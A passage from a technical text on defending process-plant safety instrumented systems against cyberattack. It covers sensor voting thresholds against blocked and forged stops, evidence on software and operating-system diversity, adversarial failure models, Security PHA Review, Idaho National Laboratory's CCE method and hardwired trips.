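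Ladkin finds IEC 61511 incomplete even where it is specific. For example, it requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access. A plant might reasonably consider its security guards, who already control the gates. Guards patrol in pairs so that each can watch the other, but one may not be able to see what the other is doing at a keyboard.

In a harsher message about the third edition, he wrote that the 2022 draft left cybersecurity out "essentially completely", and that he had reduced his part in the revision from December 2019 because of how the committee handled the subject. He called IEC TR 63069 awful and objected to a proposal to turn it, with few changes to the text, into a technical specification, which would contain requirements. The 2026 summary of Part 1 still refers to TR 63069 as a technical report.

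He blames companies trying to avoid liability and, for the weaknesses themselves, suppliers that will not put in the effort to remove them. He says about 90% of the published vulnerabilities in industrial control products come from software that does not properly check what kind of data it receives, and that modern tools make removing them manageable. He gives no count to support the 90% figure, and he was a participant who had lost an argument, so both the figure and the motives he alleges need checking. His description of the draft is only slightly exaggerated, since the 2025 version keeps attackers in the hazard analysis and almost nowhere else.

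Keeping separate teams and separate documents seems right to me as an arrangement for the work, but not as an arrangement for the conclusion.

A worker near the vessel faces the combined risk of faults and attacks, so the owner who accepts that risk needs to see the results for both together. The person who signs the safety file should therefore also sign off on the assumption that the security measures work.

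### What regulators ask

Regulators have begun to fill some of the gaps in the standards. In March 2017 the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety in industrial plants, published OG86, its guidance on cybersecurity for industrial control systems. OG86 is written for the regulator's inspectors, so plant operators can learn from it what an inspector will look for. According to Ladkin's chapter, it is very specific and tells users how to deal with the weaknesses of particular devices. He contrasts it with a German application rule from the engineering association VDE, which sets out principles and categories of protection and discusses conflicts between their goals.

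In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery legally requires manufacturers to protect machines against attackers. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and, under a 2023 correction, applies from 20 January 2027. Where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, a machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of both legitimate and illegitimate interventions in that software.

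The regulation applies to machines and safety components, so it would apply to the machine with the rotating blade and the interlocked cover, but not to the Qatar reactor as a whole. A manufacturer that lets technicians change the interlock's program remotely has to consider an intruder who makes the controller treat an open cover as closed.

IEC 62061, the functional-safety standard for machinery, does not specify how the manufacturer should do this. It excludes specific security measures and refers to the technical report IEC TR 63074 (IEC, 2021). A manufacturer could therefore calculate a correct SIL for the interlock under IEC 62061 and still have to show separately that the machine meets the regulation.

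## Choosing a voting arrangement against blocked and forged stops

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 leave the plant's engineers to decide how many sensors watch for the same danger and how many must signal it before the equipment stops. They usually choose this voting arrangement by weighing the PFD against the rate of spurious trips. If someone may try to block or forge a stop, the engineers also need to know how many sensors the attacker would have to control, and whether controlling one makes it easier to control the others.

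### The harm from an unneeded stop

SIL accounting treats an unneeded stop as a safe failure, so a stop function that shuts the plant down every week for no reason can still be SIL 3. The minimum redundancy rules in IEC 61508 even count safe failures in a device's favour, because they depend on the share of its failures that are either safe or caught by diagnostics. IEC 61511 requires the plant to state the highest spurious trip rate it will accept, and some engineers rate unneeded stops on a separate scale according to their cost. Both measures cover stops caused by faults, not stops caused by an attacker.

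An unneeded stop can cause lost production, stress on the equipment, and hazards while the crew restarts the system (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*). The Saudi refinery had to restart twice in one summer. If a plant supplies electricity, heat or clean water, a forged stop also harms people outside it. Some stops are dangerous in themselves. Nigam and colleagues give the example of an airbag, which is not safe if an intruder can easily deploy it at any time.

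Repeated forged stops may also lead to a blocked one, because operators who have seen a stop act without cause five times in a month will be tempted to bypass it, and their managers may encourage them. An attacker who wanted an accident could start with forged stops and wait for the staff to disable the protection.

### How many channels an attacker needs

In an MooN arrangement, the equipment stops only when at least M of the N channels signal a stop. An attacker can therefore forge a stop by controlling M channels. To block a stop, the attacker must keep at least N − M + 1 channels from signalling, so that at most M − 1 still can.

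| Arrangement | Channels to silence to block a stop | Channels to control to forge a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1oo2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2oo2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2oo3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2oo4 | 3 | 2 |

In an M-out-of-N arrangement, the number of sensors an attacker must compromise to forge a stop and the number needed to block one add up to N + 1. With a fixed set of sensors, changing M raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount. Adding a sensor lets the engineer raise either number by one without lowering the other.

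Suppose the stop has to survive f compromised channels, whatever the attacker does with them. Forging must take more than f channels, so M has to be at least f + 1. Blocking must also take more than f, so N − M + 1 has to be at least f + 1, which means that N is at least M + f. With the smallest permitted M, this gives

N ≥ 2f + 1, with M = f + 1 when N = 2f + 1

Surviving one compromised channel therefore takes 2oo3, and surviving two takes 3oo5. The same reasoning applies when blocked stops are a greater concern than forged ones, or the reverse. Surviving b silenced channels or g forged ones takes N = b + g + 1 channels, with M = g + 1 votes required to stop. For example, 2oo4 survives two silenced channels or one forged one.

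These numbers are for a single trustworthy voter that receives every channel's signal. Computers that must agree by exchanging messages need more copies, because a compromised one can send different values to different neighbours. *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) gives the usual requirement as 3t + 1 copies to tolerate t compromised ones, so tolerating one takes four copies instead of three. The thresholds do not apply if an attacker can rewrite the logic solver's program, which usually contains the voter.

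### Comparison with the random-fault ranking

The next table gives the figures an engineer would normally compare. The PFDs are for the pressure sensor used earlier, with yearly tests and a β of 5%. The spurious trip figures assume that each sensor falsely signals a stop once in 20 years, that a repair takes three days, and that 5% of false signals affect all the sensors together. The last column gives the PFD after an attacker has silenced one sensor without anyone noticing.

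| Arrangement | PFD | One spurious trip in about | PFD with one sensor silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 20 years | 1 |
| 1oo2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 years | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 2oo2 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 390 years | 1 |
| 2oo3 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 380 years | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 2oo4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 370 years | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

A 2oo3 arrangement is attractive when faults are the only concern because its PFD is nearly as low as that of 1oo2 and its spurious trip rate is nearly as low as that of 2oo2.

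The arrangements rank in roughly the same order by PFD as by attack thresholds, but the sizes of the PFD differences don't show how much harder one arrangement is to attack than another. The PFD of 2oo4 is barely lower than that of 1oo2, because shared causes account for almost all of both figures. However, an attacker has to silence three sensors to block a stop in 2oo4, compared with two in 1oo2, and has to control two sensors instead of one to forge a stop. The PFD of 2oo2 is twice that of a single sensor, but silencing one sensor defeats either arrangement.

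The last column shows a weakness of 2oo3 that is not visible from the thresholds. With one sensor silenced, the other two can still stop the equipment, but only if both work. The PFD rises to 4.3 × 10⁻³, about twice that of a plant with a single uncompromised sensor. An attacker who silences one sensor and then waits for an ordinary fault in either of the others has a far better chance of blocking a stop than the threshold of two suggests. With 2oo4, the remaining three sensors still form a 2oo3 group.

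Maintenance weakens 2oo3 voting against attack. While a technician has one of the three sensors out for repair, the other two vote 2oo2 if the logic solver ignores the missing sensor, and 1oo2 if it counts the missing sensor as a vote to stop. An attacker who knows the repair schedule then needs to compromise only one sensor to block a stop in the first case or forge one in the second.

### Whether one compromise leaves the others intact

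A voting threshold of two protects the plant only if the attacker has to compromise each channel separately. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) illustrates this with the Internet's 13 root name servers, which are meant to keep the service going as long as one of them works. If an attacker has to guess a different password for each server, 13 servers mean 13 times the effort. If the attacker finds a defect that opens a back door in all of them, the extra servers add almost no protection. In the worst case, damage to one server can subvert the whole set, so each added server gives the attacker another target. If each of three sensors had an independent 0.01 chance of compromise and one compromised sensor could spoil the vote, the chance of losing the stop would be 0.030, and a fourth sensor would raise it to 0.039.

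Redundant controllers are usually close to the back-door case because they run identical programs. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem with ordinary software defects in nuclear control systems. They adapted Humphreys' checklist so that β can reach 0.999 for software, compared with 0.3 for hardware.

The obvious remedy is diversity, which means making the channels different so that an attack that works on one fails on the next. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from software.

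### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the versions vote. The method relies on the assumption that different teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

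Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the mistakes the programs had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

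The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on seven inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Programs written far apart also failed together more often than chance would predict. One from Virginia and one from California did so 325 times, when about two were expected.

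About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computer arithmetic has limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

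The result annoyed supporters of the method, including Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that the problem was small and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

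In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles study had counted matching faults, whereas a voter acts on outputs, and two quite different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. They added that the study's 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, so its six programs had nearly the same design. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs that one of the critics had worked on. It used a development method close to the one in Los Angeles and also found that failures were not independent.

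The reply is one side's account of a bitter argument, but its main point seems right. The critics had not tested for independence, and the larger study, which had, rejected it. Both studies used short programs, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications.

Another objection was that the experiment counted a group of programs as failing whenever a majority was wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and a voter could have detected the disagreement. This may matter for the students' programs, which each had 241 outputs, but it does not matter for a stop. Each channel either signals a stop or does not, so any two channels that are wrong at the same time give the same wrong answer.

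Diversity still helps. On average, three of the students' programs voting together failed on 0.00004 of the inputs, about 17 times less often than one program alone. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.000001. In the beta-factor model, the programs had a β of about 6%, slightly above the highest value in the IEC 61508 checklist for logic solvers and far below the 100% for identical copies.

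But that 6% applies to inputs that arrive at random. Someone who can choose the input needs to find only one on which a majority fails, and the experiment shows that such inputs can exist even for carefully separated programs. More testing is unlikely to settle whether a particular set of programs has any. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems need.

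### Flaws shared between operating systems

Data on security flaws come closer to what an attacker would use. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) counted how many flaws affected more than one of 11 operating systems. They used the 2,270 flaws that a US government database listed for these systems between 1994 and 2011, after removing doubtful entries.

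The setting closest to a safety controller is a server in a locked room with no applications beyond the one it exists to run, which attackers can reach only over the network. There, 21 of the 55 possible pairs of systems shared no flaws at all. Debian, a version of Linux, shared none with Windows Server 2008. Windows Server 2003 and 2008, on the other hand, shared 40. Larger groups of systems had very few flaws in common:

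| Number of systems affected | Flaws |
|---|---|
| 2 | 130 |
| 3 | 43 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 |

If the channels run different systems, an attacker who wants to take over f + 1 of them may need f + 1 separate unpatched flaws. A supplier may fix the first flaw before the attacker finds the last. This second benefit is weaker in industry, where the FBI found older versions of the refinery's controller still in use almost four years after the fix.

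The counts are a rough guide. Garcia and colleagues assumed that one attack would work on every system with a given flaw, which is pessimistic because an attacker may have to write a separate version for each system. But the database cannot list flaws that only attackers know about. The data are also old and do not directly cover transmitters or logic solvers.

Products from different brands can share components. Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, studied six server operating systems over the period 2012 to 2017. Three were versions of Linux from different suppliers, and on average 40% of their flaws were in the Linux kernel, the core that all three share. Two makes of pressure transmitter could likewise contain the same communications chip or the same HART software, and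 the buyer would have to ask to find out.

### Picking channels with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between merely using different products and choosing them so that one is strong where the other is weak. They give a formula for two defences, A and B:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Here Q_A and Q_B are the average probabilities that A and B fail, and the covariance measures how far the same attacks defeat both. The formula was intended for intrusion detectors, but it applies equally to two sensors.

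Suppose that half of all attacks come over the network and half involve tampering on site. A network attack compromises a networked level transmitter with probability 0.19, and tampering does so with probability 0.01, which averages 0.10. The probability that an attack compromises two such transmitters is 0.018 even if the attacker has to start afresh on the second, and 0.10 if whatever works on one always works on the other. If one of them is replaced with a sensor that has the opposite weaknesses, such as a float switch on its own cable in an accessible spot, the new sensor also averages 0.10, but the probability that both are compromised is only 0.0019.

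The gain is even larger if the attacker can choose the kind of attack. The attacker would attack two networked transmitters over the network and succeed with probability at least 0.036, compared with 0.0019 for either kind of attack on the mixed pair.

Using diverse equipment requires two sets of spare parts and two calibration procedures, and a crew that has to know both may make more mistakes with each. *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (2025) describes a design for replicated computer systems that limits this burden by splitting each copy into small parts and diversifying only the critical ones. For most stops, using different sensors with identical logic solvers would put the diversity in the wrong place, since one change to the program defeats all the solvers.

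### When a signal disappears

An attacker can stop a channel from reporting a rising level by making it send a normal reading, or by cutting its cable, jamming its radio link or crashing its electronics so that it sends nothing. Whether the second method works depends on how the voter treats a missing signal.

| Voter's response to a missing signal | Attacker who can only cut, jam or crash channels | Attacker who can send false readings |
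|---|---|---|
| Counts it as a call for a stop | Can forge a stop with M channels, cannot block one | Can do both, at the usual thresholds |
| Ignores it | Can block a stop with N − M + 1 channels, cannot forge one | Can do both, at the usual thresholds |

Fail-safe designs treat a missing signal as a call to stop, so cutting or jamming the signal produces a forged stop instead of a blocked one. This is normally a good tradeoff, but it means the easiest attacks work for anyone who only wants to shut the plant down.

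Voting gives little protection against attacks that forge a stop by knocking out sensors or controllers, because they tend to hit several channels at once. A jammer strong enough to drown out one of three radio sensors on a vessel will probably drown out the other two, so forging a stop in a 2oo3 group takes no more effort than with a single sensor. Diverse channels may not help either. Of the seven flaws that Garcia and colleagues found in four or more operating systems, three let an attacker disrupt the system's network service but not take control of it. They took some comfort from this because the data stay intact, but in a fail-safe stop, a controller that drops off the network causes a trip.

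Many designs wait briefly before treating silence as a call to trip, so that a burst of interference does not shut down the plant. A jammer can blind the system for as long as that wait lasts. If the liquid in a reactor took five minutes to rise from the trip limit to the rim, a ten-second wait would use up very little of that time. A jammer who let one message through every nine seconds to avoid a trip would also let the true level through.

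Some designers make a system stop or disconnect when its programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system in Gothenburg that ran two different programs and switched the signals to red whenever their results differed. To block a red signal, an attacker would have to corrupt both programs in the same way, but corrupting one is enough to stop the trains. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 also ran two programs and disconnected when they disagreed, which was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for landing without them.

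### When both directions are dangerous

The choice is easy for the railway because it has an obvious safe state. Where a blocked stop and a forged stop can both do harm, an engineer can compare arrangements by the chance that an attack causes each one. The next table assumes that the attacker has a 0.1 chance of taking over each channel and that taking over one does not help with the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of blocking a stop | Chance of forging a stop |
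|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1oo2 | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| 2oo2 | 0.19 | 0.010 |
| 2oo3 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 2oo4 | 0.0037 | 0.052 |
| 3oo5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |

If as many attackers try to block a stop as to forge one, 1oo2 is better than 2oo3 only when a blocked stop is more than nine times as bad as a forged one. This threshold is (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of taking over one channel, so it rises to 99 for channels that are hard to compromise (p = 0.01). 2oo4 is better than 2oo3 whenever a blocked stop is worse than a forged one, and 3oo4 is better than 2oo3 whenever a forged stop is worse. If one method works on every channel, all the figures in the table become 0.10, and the plant would do better to spend the money for another sensor on making the existing sensors different from one another.

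On the Qatar reactor, a forged overflow stop closes the inlet and interrupts production, while an overflow could kill two people. Two deaths are surely more than 99 times as bad as an interrupted run. But a blocked stop causes an overflow only if the level also rises, and the dike contains 99 overflows in 100, so the expected harm from each blocked stop is much smaller than the worst case. There may also be many more people who would like to shut a plant down than to flood it. Whoever chooses 1oo2 or 2oo3 has made a judgement about these ratios, and that judgement should be in the safety file along with the PFD.

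Voting is a poor tool when a blocked stop and a forged stop can each kill, because making one harder with the same sensors makes the other easier. Changing what the stop does is usually better. If a stop function closes the coolant valve as well as the inlet valve, the simplest protection against a meltdown caused by a forged stop is to take the coolant valve out of that function. Pipework can also help. A second inlet valve in series makes a stop harder to block, and a second coolant line in parallel makes cooling harder to lose, since both lines would have to close.

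If the coolant valve has to stay in the function, perhaps because a leaking jacket is itself a hazard, the plant can set a separate vote for each action. The same three sensors could close the inlet when any one of them signals a trip, and the coolant valve only when all three do. An attacker who controls one sensor could then interrupt production but not the cooling. Both votes would still depend on the same logic solver.

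## Designing the stop path for a stated attacker

How much voting helps depends on whether the attacker can rewrite the logic solver's program. An engineer therefore describes the attacker first, then checks every accident in the hazard study against that description before choosing equipment.

### The adversarial failure model

An adversarial failure model defines what an attacker can reach, know and change, and what the attacker wants to achieve. It serves the same purpose for deliberate failures as λDU and β do for worn parts, but it uses a rule instead of a rate. The rule is that any parts within the attacker's reach may fail together, in the worst way and at the worst time.

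A design can start from the attacker described in *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory. The guide tells engineers to assume that the attacker is already inside, has every password and both network and physical access, understands the equipment and the process, and has the necessary tools and expertise. This avoids any argument about whether the firewall would have stopped the attacker. The laboratory bases the assumption on the view that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a network will get in.

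For a single stop function, unlimited physical access is too much to assume. No valve is sure to close after someone has spent an hour on it with tools. The engineer can keep the assumptions about knowledge and resources but narrow the access, and has to write down where the limit lies. For the Qatar reactor, the model might look like this:

| Question | Entry for the overflow stop |
|---|---|
| What can the attacker reach? | The BPCS, the operators' screens, the data link, the laptop that programs the logic solver, and any computer that configures instruments |
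| What is out of reach? | The vessel, valves, cables and cabinets, which are behind locked doors |
| What does the attacker know? | The piping drawings, the trip limit, the logic solver's program and the dates of the proof tests |
| What can the attacker change? | Any program, setting or displayed value in the equipment within reach, several at once |
| What is the aim? | To block the stop while raising the level, to force a stop, or to hide a change until later |

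The second row needs the most scrutiny, because the rest of the design depends on it. StJohn-Green and Wetherill imagine a disgruntled employee who wants a storage tank to overflow. The employee would have to defeat both the control system and the safety system, which StJohn-Green and Wetherill think would be fairly simple for someone who understands instruments and has access to them. The plant needs a separate model for this employee, whose obstacles are locks, colleagues and a second valve, because a model that averaged the employee and the remote intruder would describe neither.

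The failures the engineer assumes depend on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to block a stop, every device within the attacker's reach does whatever keeps the inlet open. If it is to force a stop, those devices all request one at the worst moment. If it is to hide, every screen, log and test result that passes through those devices looks normal.

### Security PHA Review

Most process plants already have a list of possible accidents from a process hazard analysis (PHA), usually done as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team divides the plant into sections and considers deviations in each, such as high pressure or reverse flow. For every deviation, the team records the causes, consequences and safeguards.

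Marszal and McGlone (2019), in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, show how to check such a study against an attacker who has taken over the control system. Both work for Kenexis, a consultancy that sells this kind of service. They call a device "hackable" if it is programmable and an attacker could alter its program. The analyst takes the accident scenarios one at a time:

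1. Check whether the attacker could produce the cause through the control system. A control valve that closes on command qualifies, but a bypass valve that someone has to crank by hand does not. If the cause does not qualify, go to the next scenario.
2. Check every safeguard in the same way. If at least one is out of the attacker's reach, go to the next scenario.
3. If the attacker can reach the cause and all the safeguards, look up how severe the accident would be and assign the security level that the company's criteria prescribe for that severity.
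4. If that level would be too hard to achieve, add a safeguard that the attacker cannot reach. The scenario then no longer affects the security level.
5. Give each zone of equipment the highest level that any of its remaining scenarios requires.

They choose the level from severity alone because they think nobody can define the frequency of deliberate acts. They add that a system is a more desirable target if attacking it could cause a worse accident, so severity partly reflects frequency. That is plausible for an attacker who wants casualties, but less so for one who wants a ransom.

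According to ISA's *Building a Resilient World*, the 2017 edition of ISA's technical report TR84.00.09 includes a related step in which the analyst looks for scenarios where an attacker could reach the initiating event and all the control barriers.

### An example with two outcomes

In *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, Marszal describes a reactor in which a chemical and hydrogen pass through several beds of catalyst. The reaction heats them, and cold hydrogen fed in between the beds cools them. If a control loop shuts off the cold hydrogen, the next bed overheats, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, and eventually the piping melts.

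The existing study lists three safeguards, and an intruder in the control system could defeat all of them. Two are alarms that operators should respond to. The intruder could disable the alarms and freeze the displayed readings. The third is a stop function in a programmable controller, whose output the intruder could hold in the "run" state.

If the likely result is a fire that kills one person, the example criteria require security level 2, and the team accepts it. If the result is a toxic cloud that kills several people outside the plant, the criteria require level 4, which Marszal says most plants could not achieve without difficult and expensive changes.

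In the second case the team looks for a safeguard that the attacker cannot reach. A pressure relief valve would not stop the reaction, and a stronger vessel would not help because the temperature has no upper limit. Marszal proposes an "analog mimic", a copy of the stop function built without a computer. A spare temperature element feeds an analogue transmitter, and a relay opens a switch when the transmitter's current passes a set value. The switch is in the 24-volt circuit that powers the valve's solenoid, so opening it releases the air and closes the valve.

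The relay can cut power to the solenoid whatever the programmable controller does, so an intruder who holds the controller's output in the "run" state cannot keep the solenoid energised.

Kenexis uses login rules to show what raising the security level means in practice. At level 1, all operators share one password. At level 2, each person has their own. At level 3, passwords must be strong and change every 90 days, and at level 4 each person also needs an identity badge. A stolen password, such as the refinery's intruders used, would work at any of the first three levels until it was next changed. Kenexis also stresses that no firewall, however robust, puts a control system out of an attacker's reach.

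### The overflow scenario

The next table applies the first two steps to the Qatar reactor. The causes come from the hazard study by Tantawy and colleagues, and the safeguards come from their LOPA.

| Cause or safeguard | Can the stated attacker reach it? |
|---|---|
| Cause: the BPCS lets the level rise | Yes |
| Cause: someone leaves a valve wrongly set | Not if the valve has only a handwheel |
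| Safeguard: the BPCS corrects the level | Yes |
| Safeguard: operators close valves by hand | Yes, because they rely on the displayed level |
| Safeguard: the stop function | Yes, through the data link or the laptop |
| Safeguard: the dike | No |

It would be a mistake to end the review here, even though the attacker cannot reach the dike and the second step, taken literally, requires nothing more. The hazard study lists the dike as mitigation, meaning it limits the harm from an overflow but does not prevent one. The dike also fails one time in 100. Under the review, a safeguard gets full credit once it is out of the attacker's reach, however often it fails through ordinary faults. If an intruder took over the BPCS and the stop function once a century, the dike alone would allow 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, 100 times the target.

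The team should therefore keep assuming that the attacker could reach everything, and add a hardwired trip like Marszal's. The trip would need its own level sensor that has no digital communication, and a relay in the solenoid circuit of shutdown valve SDV-01.

The next table compares three designs, using the SINTEF failure rates and a test every five months. It assumes that the intruder shows the operators a false level, disables the programmable stop and attacks the day before a test, when a hidden fault in the remaining equipment is most likely. It leaves out failures of the relay and the solenoid. β is 10% between the two level sensors and 8% between the two valves.

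| Design | Accidents a year from ordinary causes | Chance that a takeover ends in an accident | Takeovers that the target allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable stop alone | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | One in 79,000 years |
| With a hardwired trip on the same valve | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | One in 310 years |
| With a hardwired trip and a second inlet valve | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | One in 83 years |

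The last column is the part of the target left after ordinary causes, divided by the chance in the third column. An owner can defend a claim that takeovers happen less than once in 83 years far more easily than a claim that they happen less than once in 79,000 years.

The second valve gave no protection against a network intruder when one change to the program disabled both valves. If a trip can close them without the program, the intruder can prevent a shutdown only if a worn part fails, so redundancy is useful again because one valve can still close if the other doesn't.

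The engineer can set the trip's limit slightly above that of the programmable stop. The trip then acts only when the programmable stop has not, so if it does, the crew knows that the programmable stop is broken or that somebody has disabled it. This works against an attacker who wants to stay hidden, provided that the relay also lights a lamp on a hardwired panel, because an intruder could suppress a signal that went only to the BPCS.

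Marszal and McGlone also describe a cheaper version, which they call hack-proof, that splits the signal from the transmitter already serving the programmable stop. It is hack-proof only if nobody can change the transmitter's settings remotely, and SRI International's testers did this with other safety instruments. A rescaled transmitter would send the same false current to both the logic solver and the relay.

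### Accidents missing from the hazard study

A review of an existing study covers only the accidents someone has already listed. StJohn-Green and Wetherill object that an attacker can create a condition that the original team dismissed as not credible. In their example, an attacker drives pumps so that the flow oscillates while the sensors give false readings. Ordinary faults rarely combine like that, so a HAZOP team has little reason to consider it.

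The Qatar reactor's hazard study lists a closed coolant valve and an inlet valve stuck open as separate causes of a meltdown. An intruder in the BPCS can close the coolant valve and open the inlet valve at the same time, and the temperature might then rise too fast for a stop designed for either cause alone.

de Salis adds that safety regulators increasingly say HAZOP is not the right tool for assessing cyberattacks, although his own procedure also starts from a list of accidents. Marszal and McGlone reply that the ways in which a plant can release its contents are largely the same whether a fault or a person causes them. This seems right for most accidents, since an attacker has the same pipes, valves and chemicals to work with. A team can answer much of the objection by going through the study again with two or three causes at once.

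Marszal and McGlone also argue that few cyberattacks have caused physical damage because plants already have mechanical safeguards. The small number of damaging attacks is consistent with that, but it could also be because few attackers have tried.

The review also leaves out forced stops. Marszal and McGlone concede that in a plant that passes the review, an attacker at an operator's station could do no physical damage but might still shut the process down. Kenexis even says that if mechanical safeguards cover every scenario, the control system technically does not need passwords at all. That plant would be safe from the listed accidents but very easy to shut down. The team therefore needs a second pass to work out, for each stop function, what harm would follow if it acted at the worst moment.

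### Idaho National Laboratory's method

The guide that supplied the attacker assumptions belongs to a larger method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, writes that the laboratory developed it to help utilities against sabotage. It has four phases:

1. **Choose the worst events.** A team of engineers and security specialists lists events that would cripple the organisation, drops those that nobody could cause through a computer, and ranks the rest.
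2. **Map the systems involved.** The team looks for "unverified trust", meaning connections that people rely on without checking. On the reactor, the trust that the SIS places in the BPCS is an example.
3. **Plan the attack.** The team works out what an attacker would have to find out and do. For the overflow, that includes the trip limit, a copy of the logic solver's program and the position of its key.
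4. **Protect.** The team first tries to make the physical damage impossible by changing the equipment or the process. If it cannot, it uses the list from the third phase to detect an attacker who is collecting those items.

In the first phase, Freeman and colleagues score each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as the area affected, the duration, the cost and the danger to people. They also score breadth, meaning how many devices of the same type an attacker could hit. The reactor's overflow would score high for danger and low for breadth. An attack that disabled every logic solver of one model on a site would score high on both. A Security PHA Review could easily overlook such an attack because it takes one scenario at a time.

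Another of their criteria is whether staff could trust the system after repairing it. That question would have been useful at the refinery, which restarted in June 2017 while the intruders still had access.

Marszal's relay acts when it detects a high level, but the fourth phase can lead to a different design that makes a high level much less dangerous. The plant could add an overflow pipe below the rim that drains into a catch tank. If the pipe can carry the full inlet flow and the tank is large enough, no program can make the vessel spill. The liquid must be safe to drain while it is still reacting, and someone must notice before the tank is full.

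Security PHA Review goes quickly through every scenario in the plant's existing hazard study, so it suits a plant with hundreds of them. Freeman and colleagues describe their own method, CCE, as a considerable undertaking. It examines a few events in depth, with the advantage that the list of events does not depend on the hazard study. A large plant could reasonably use the review for everything and CCE for its few worst events.

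### What each safeguard assumes

**Relief devices.** A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes it, and the valve then vents the contents to a safe place. A rupture disc is a thin metal disc that tears at a set pressure. It costs less than a relief valve, but the crew has to replace it afterwards. Neither device has a program. Both work only if the designer sized them for the largest flow the attacker can create, which may be more than any single fault would produce, and if nobody has shut a hand valve on the pipe leading to them. The reactor overflows when its level is too high, and a relief valve does not detect level.

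A hardwired trip relay can be as reliable as the rest of a stop function, and its limit can only be changed by hand with a screwdriver. This prevents remote intruders from changing the limit, but it is awkward on a plant that changes recipes every week. The relay also adds another source of spurious trips, and its protection depends on its sensor and wiring being separate from anything programmable.

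A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. If data can flow only from the SIS to the BPCS, operators still see the LT-02 reading, but an intruder in the BPCS cannot send anything back. In the Cyber LOPA example, this lowers the required RRF from 500 to 210 if direct attacks on the SIS remain as likely.

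A one-way link works only if the SIS needs nothing from the BPCS. Under Modbus, the protocol on the reactor's link, one device requests a reading and another replies, so the plant has to install a small computer on the safety side to collect the readings and send them across. Operators who used to reset or bypass the stop from their screens need a hardwired panel to do so. The link also doesn't prevent an attack through the laptop that programs the logic solver. StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that someone could use a USB port to add a wireless connection to the outside world, which would bypass the one-way link.

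**Physical mode switches.** If staff need a logic solver's key in the program position for eight hours a year, an intruder who tries at a random moment has about a 0.1% chance of finding it there, but a patient one can wait for the next maintenance day. The switch also protects the logic solver only if staff turn the key back, which they did not do at the refinery. A lock that releases the key only in the run position would help, because the technician could not return the key without first leaving program mode. The switch should physically interrupt the circuit that writes to the program memory. If the firmware instead reads the switch's position and allows or blocks changes accordingly, a flaw in the firmware can defeat the switch.

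The relay in the solenoid circuit does not depend on the BPCS or the logic solver. A stop that instead commanded the BPCS to close its control valve, CV-01, would work after many ordinary faults, but an intruder in the BPCS would ignore the command.

The same test applies to the valve. Many valves have a positioner, a small computer that adjusts the air pressure. The solenoid should release air directly from the actuator, the part that moves the valve. If the solenoid only cuts off the positioner's air supply, the actuator's air may have to escape through a device that the attacker controls.

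### Authenticated messages

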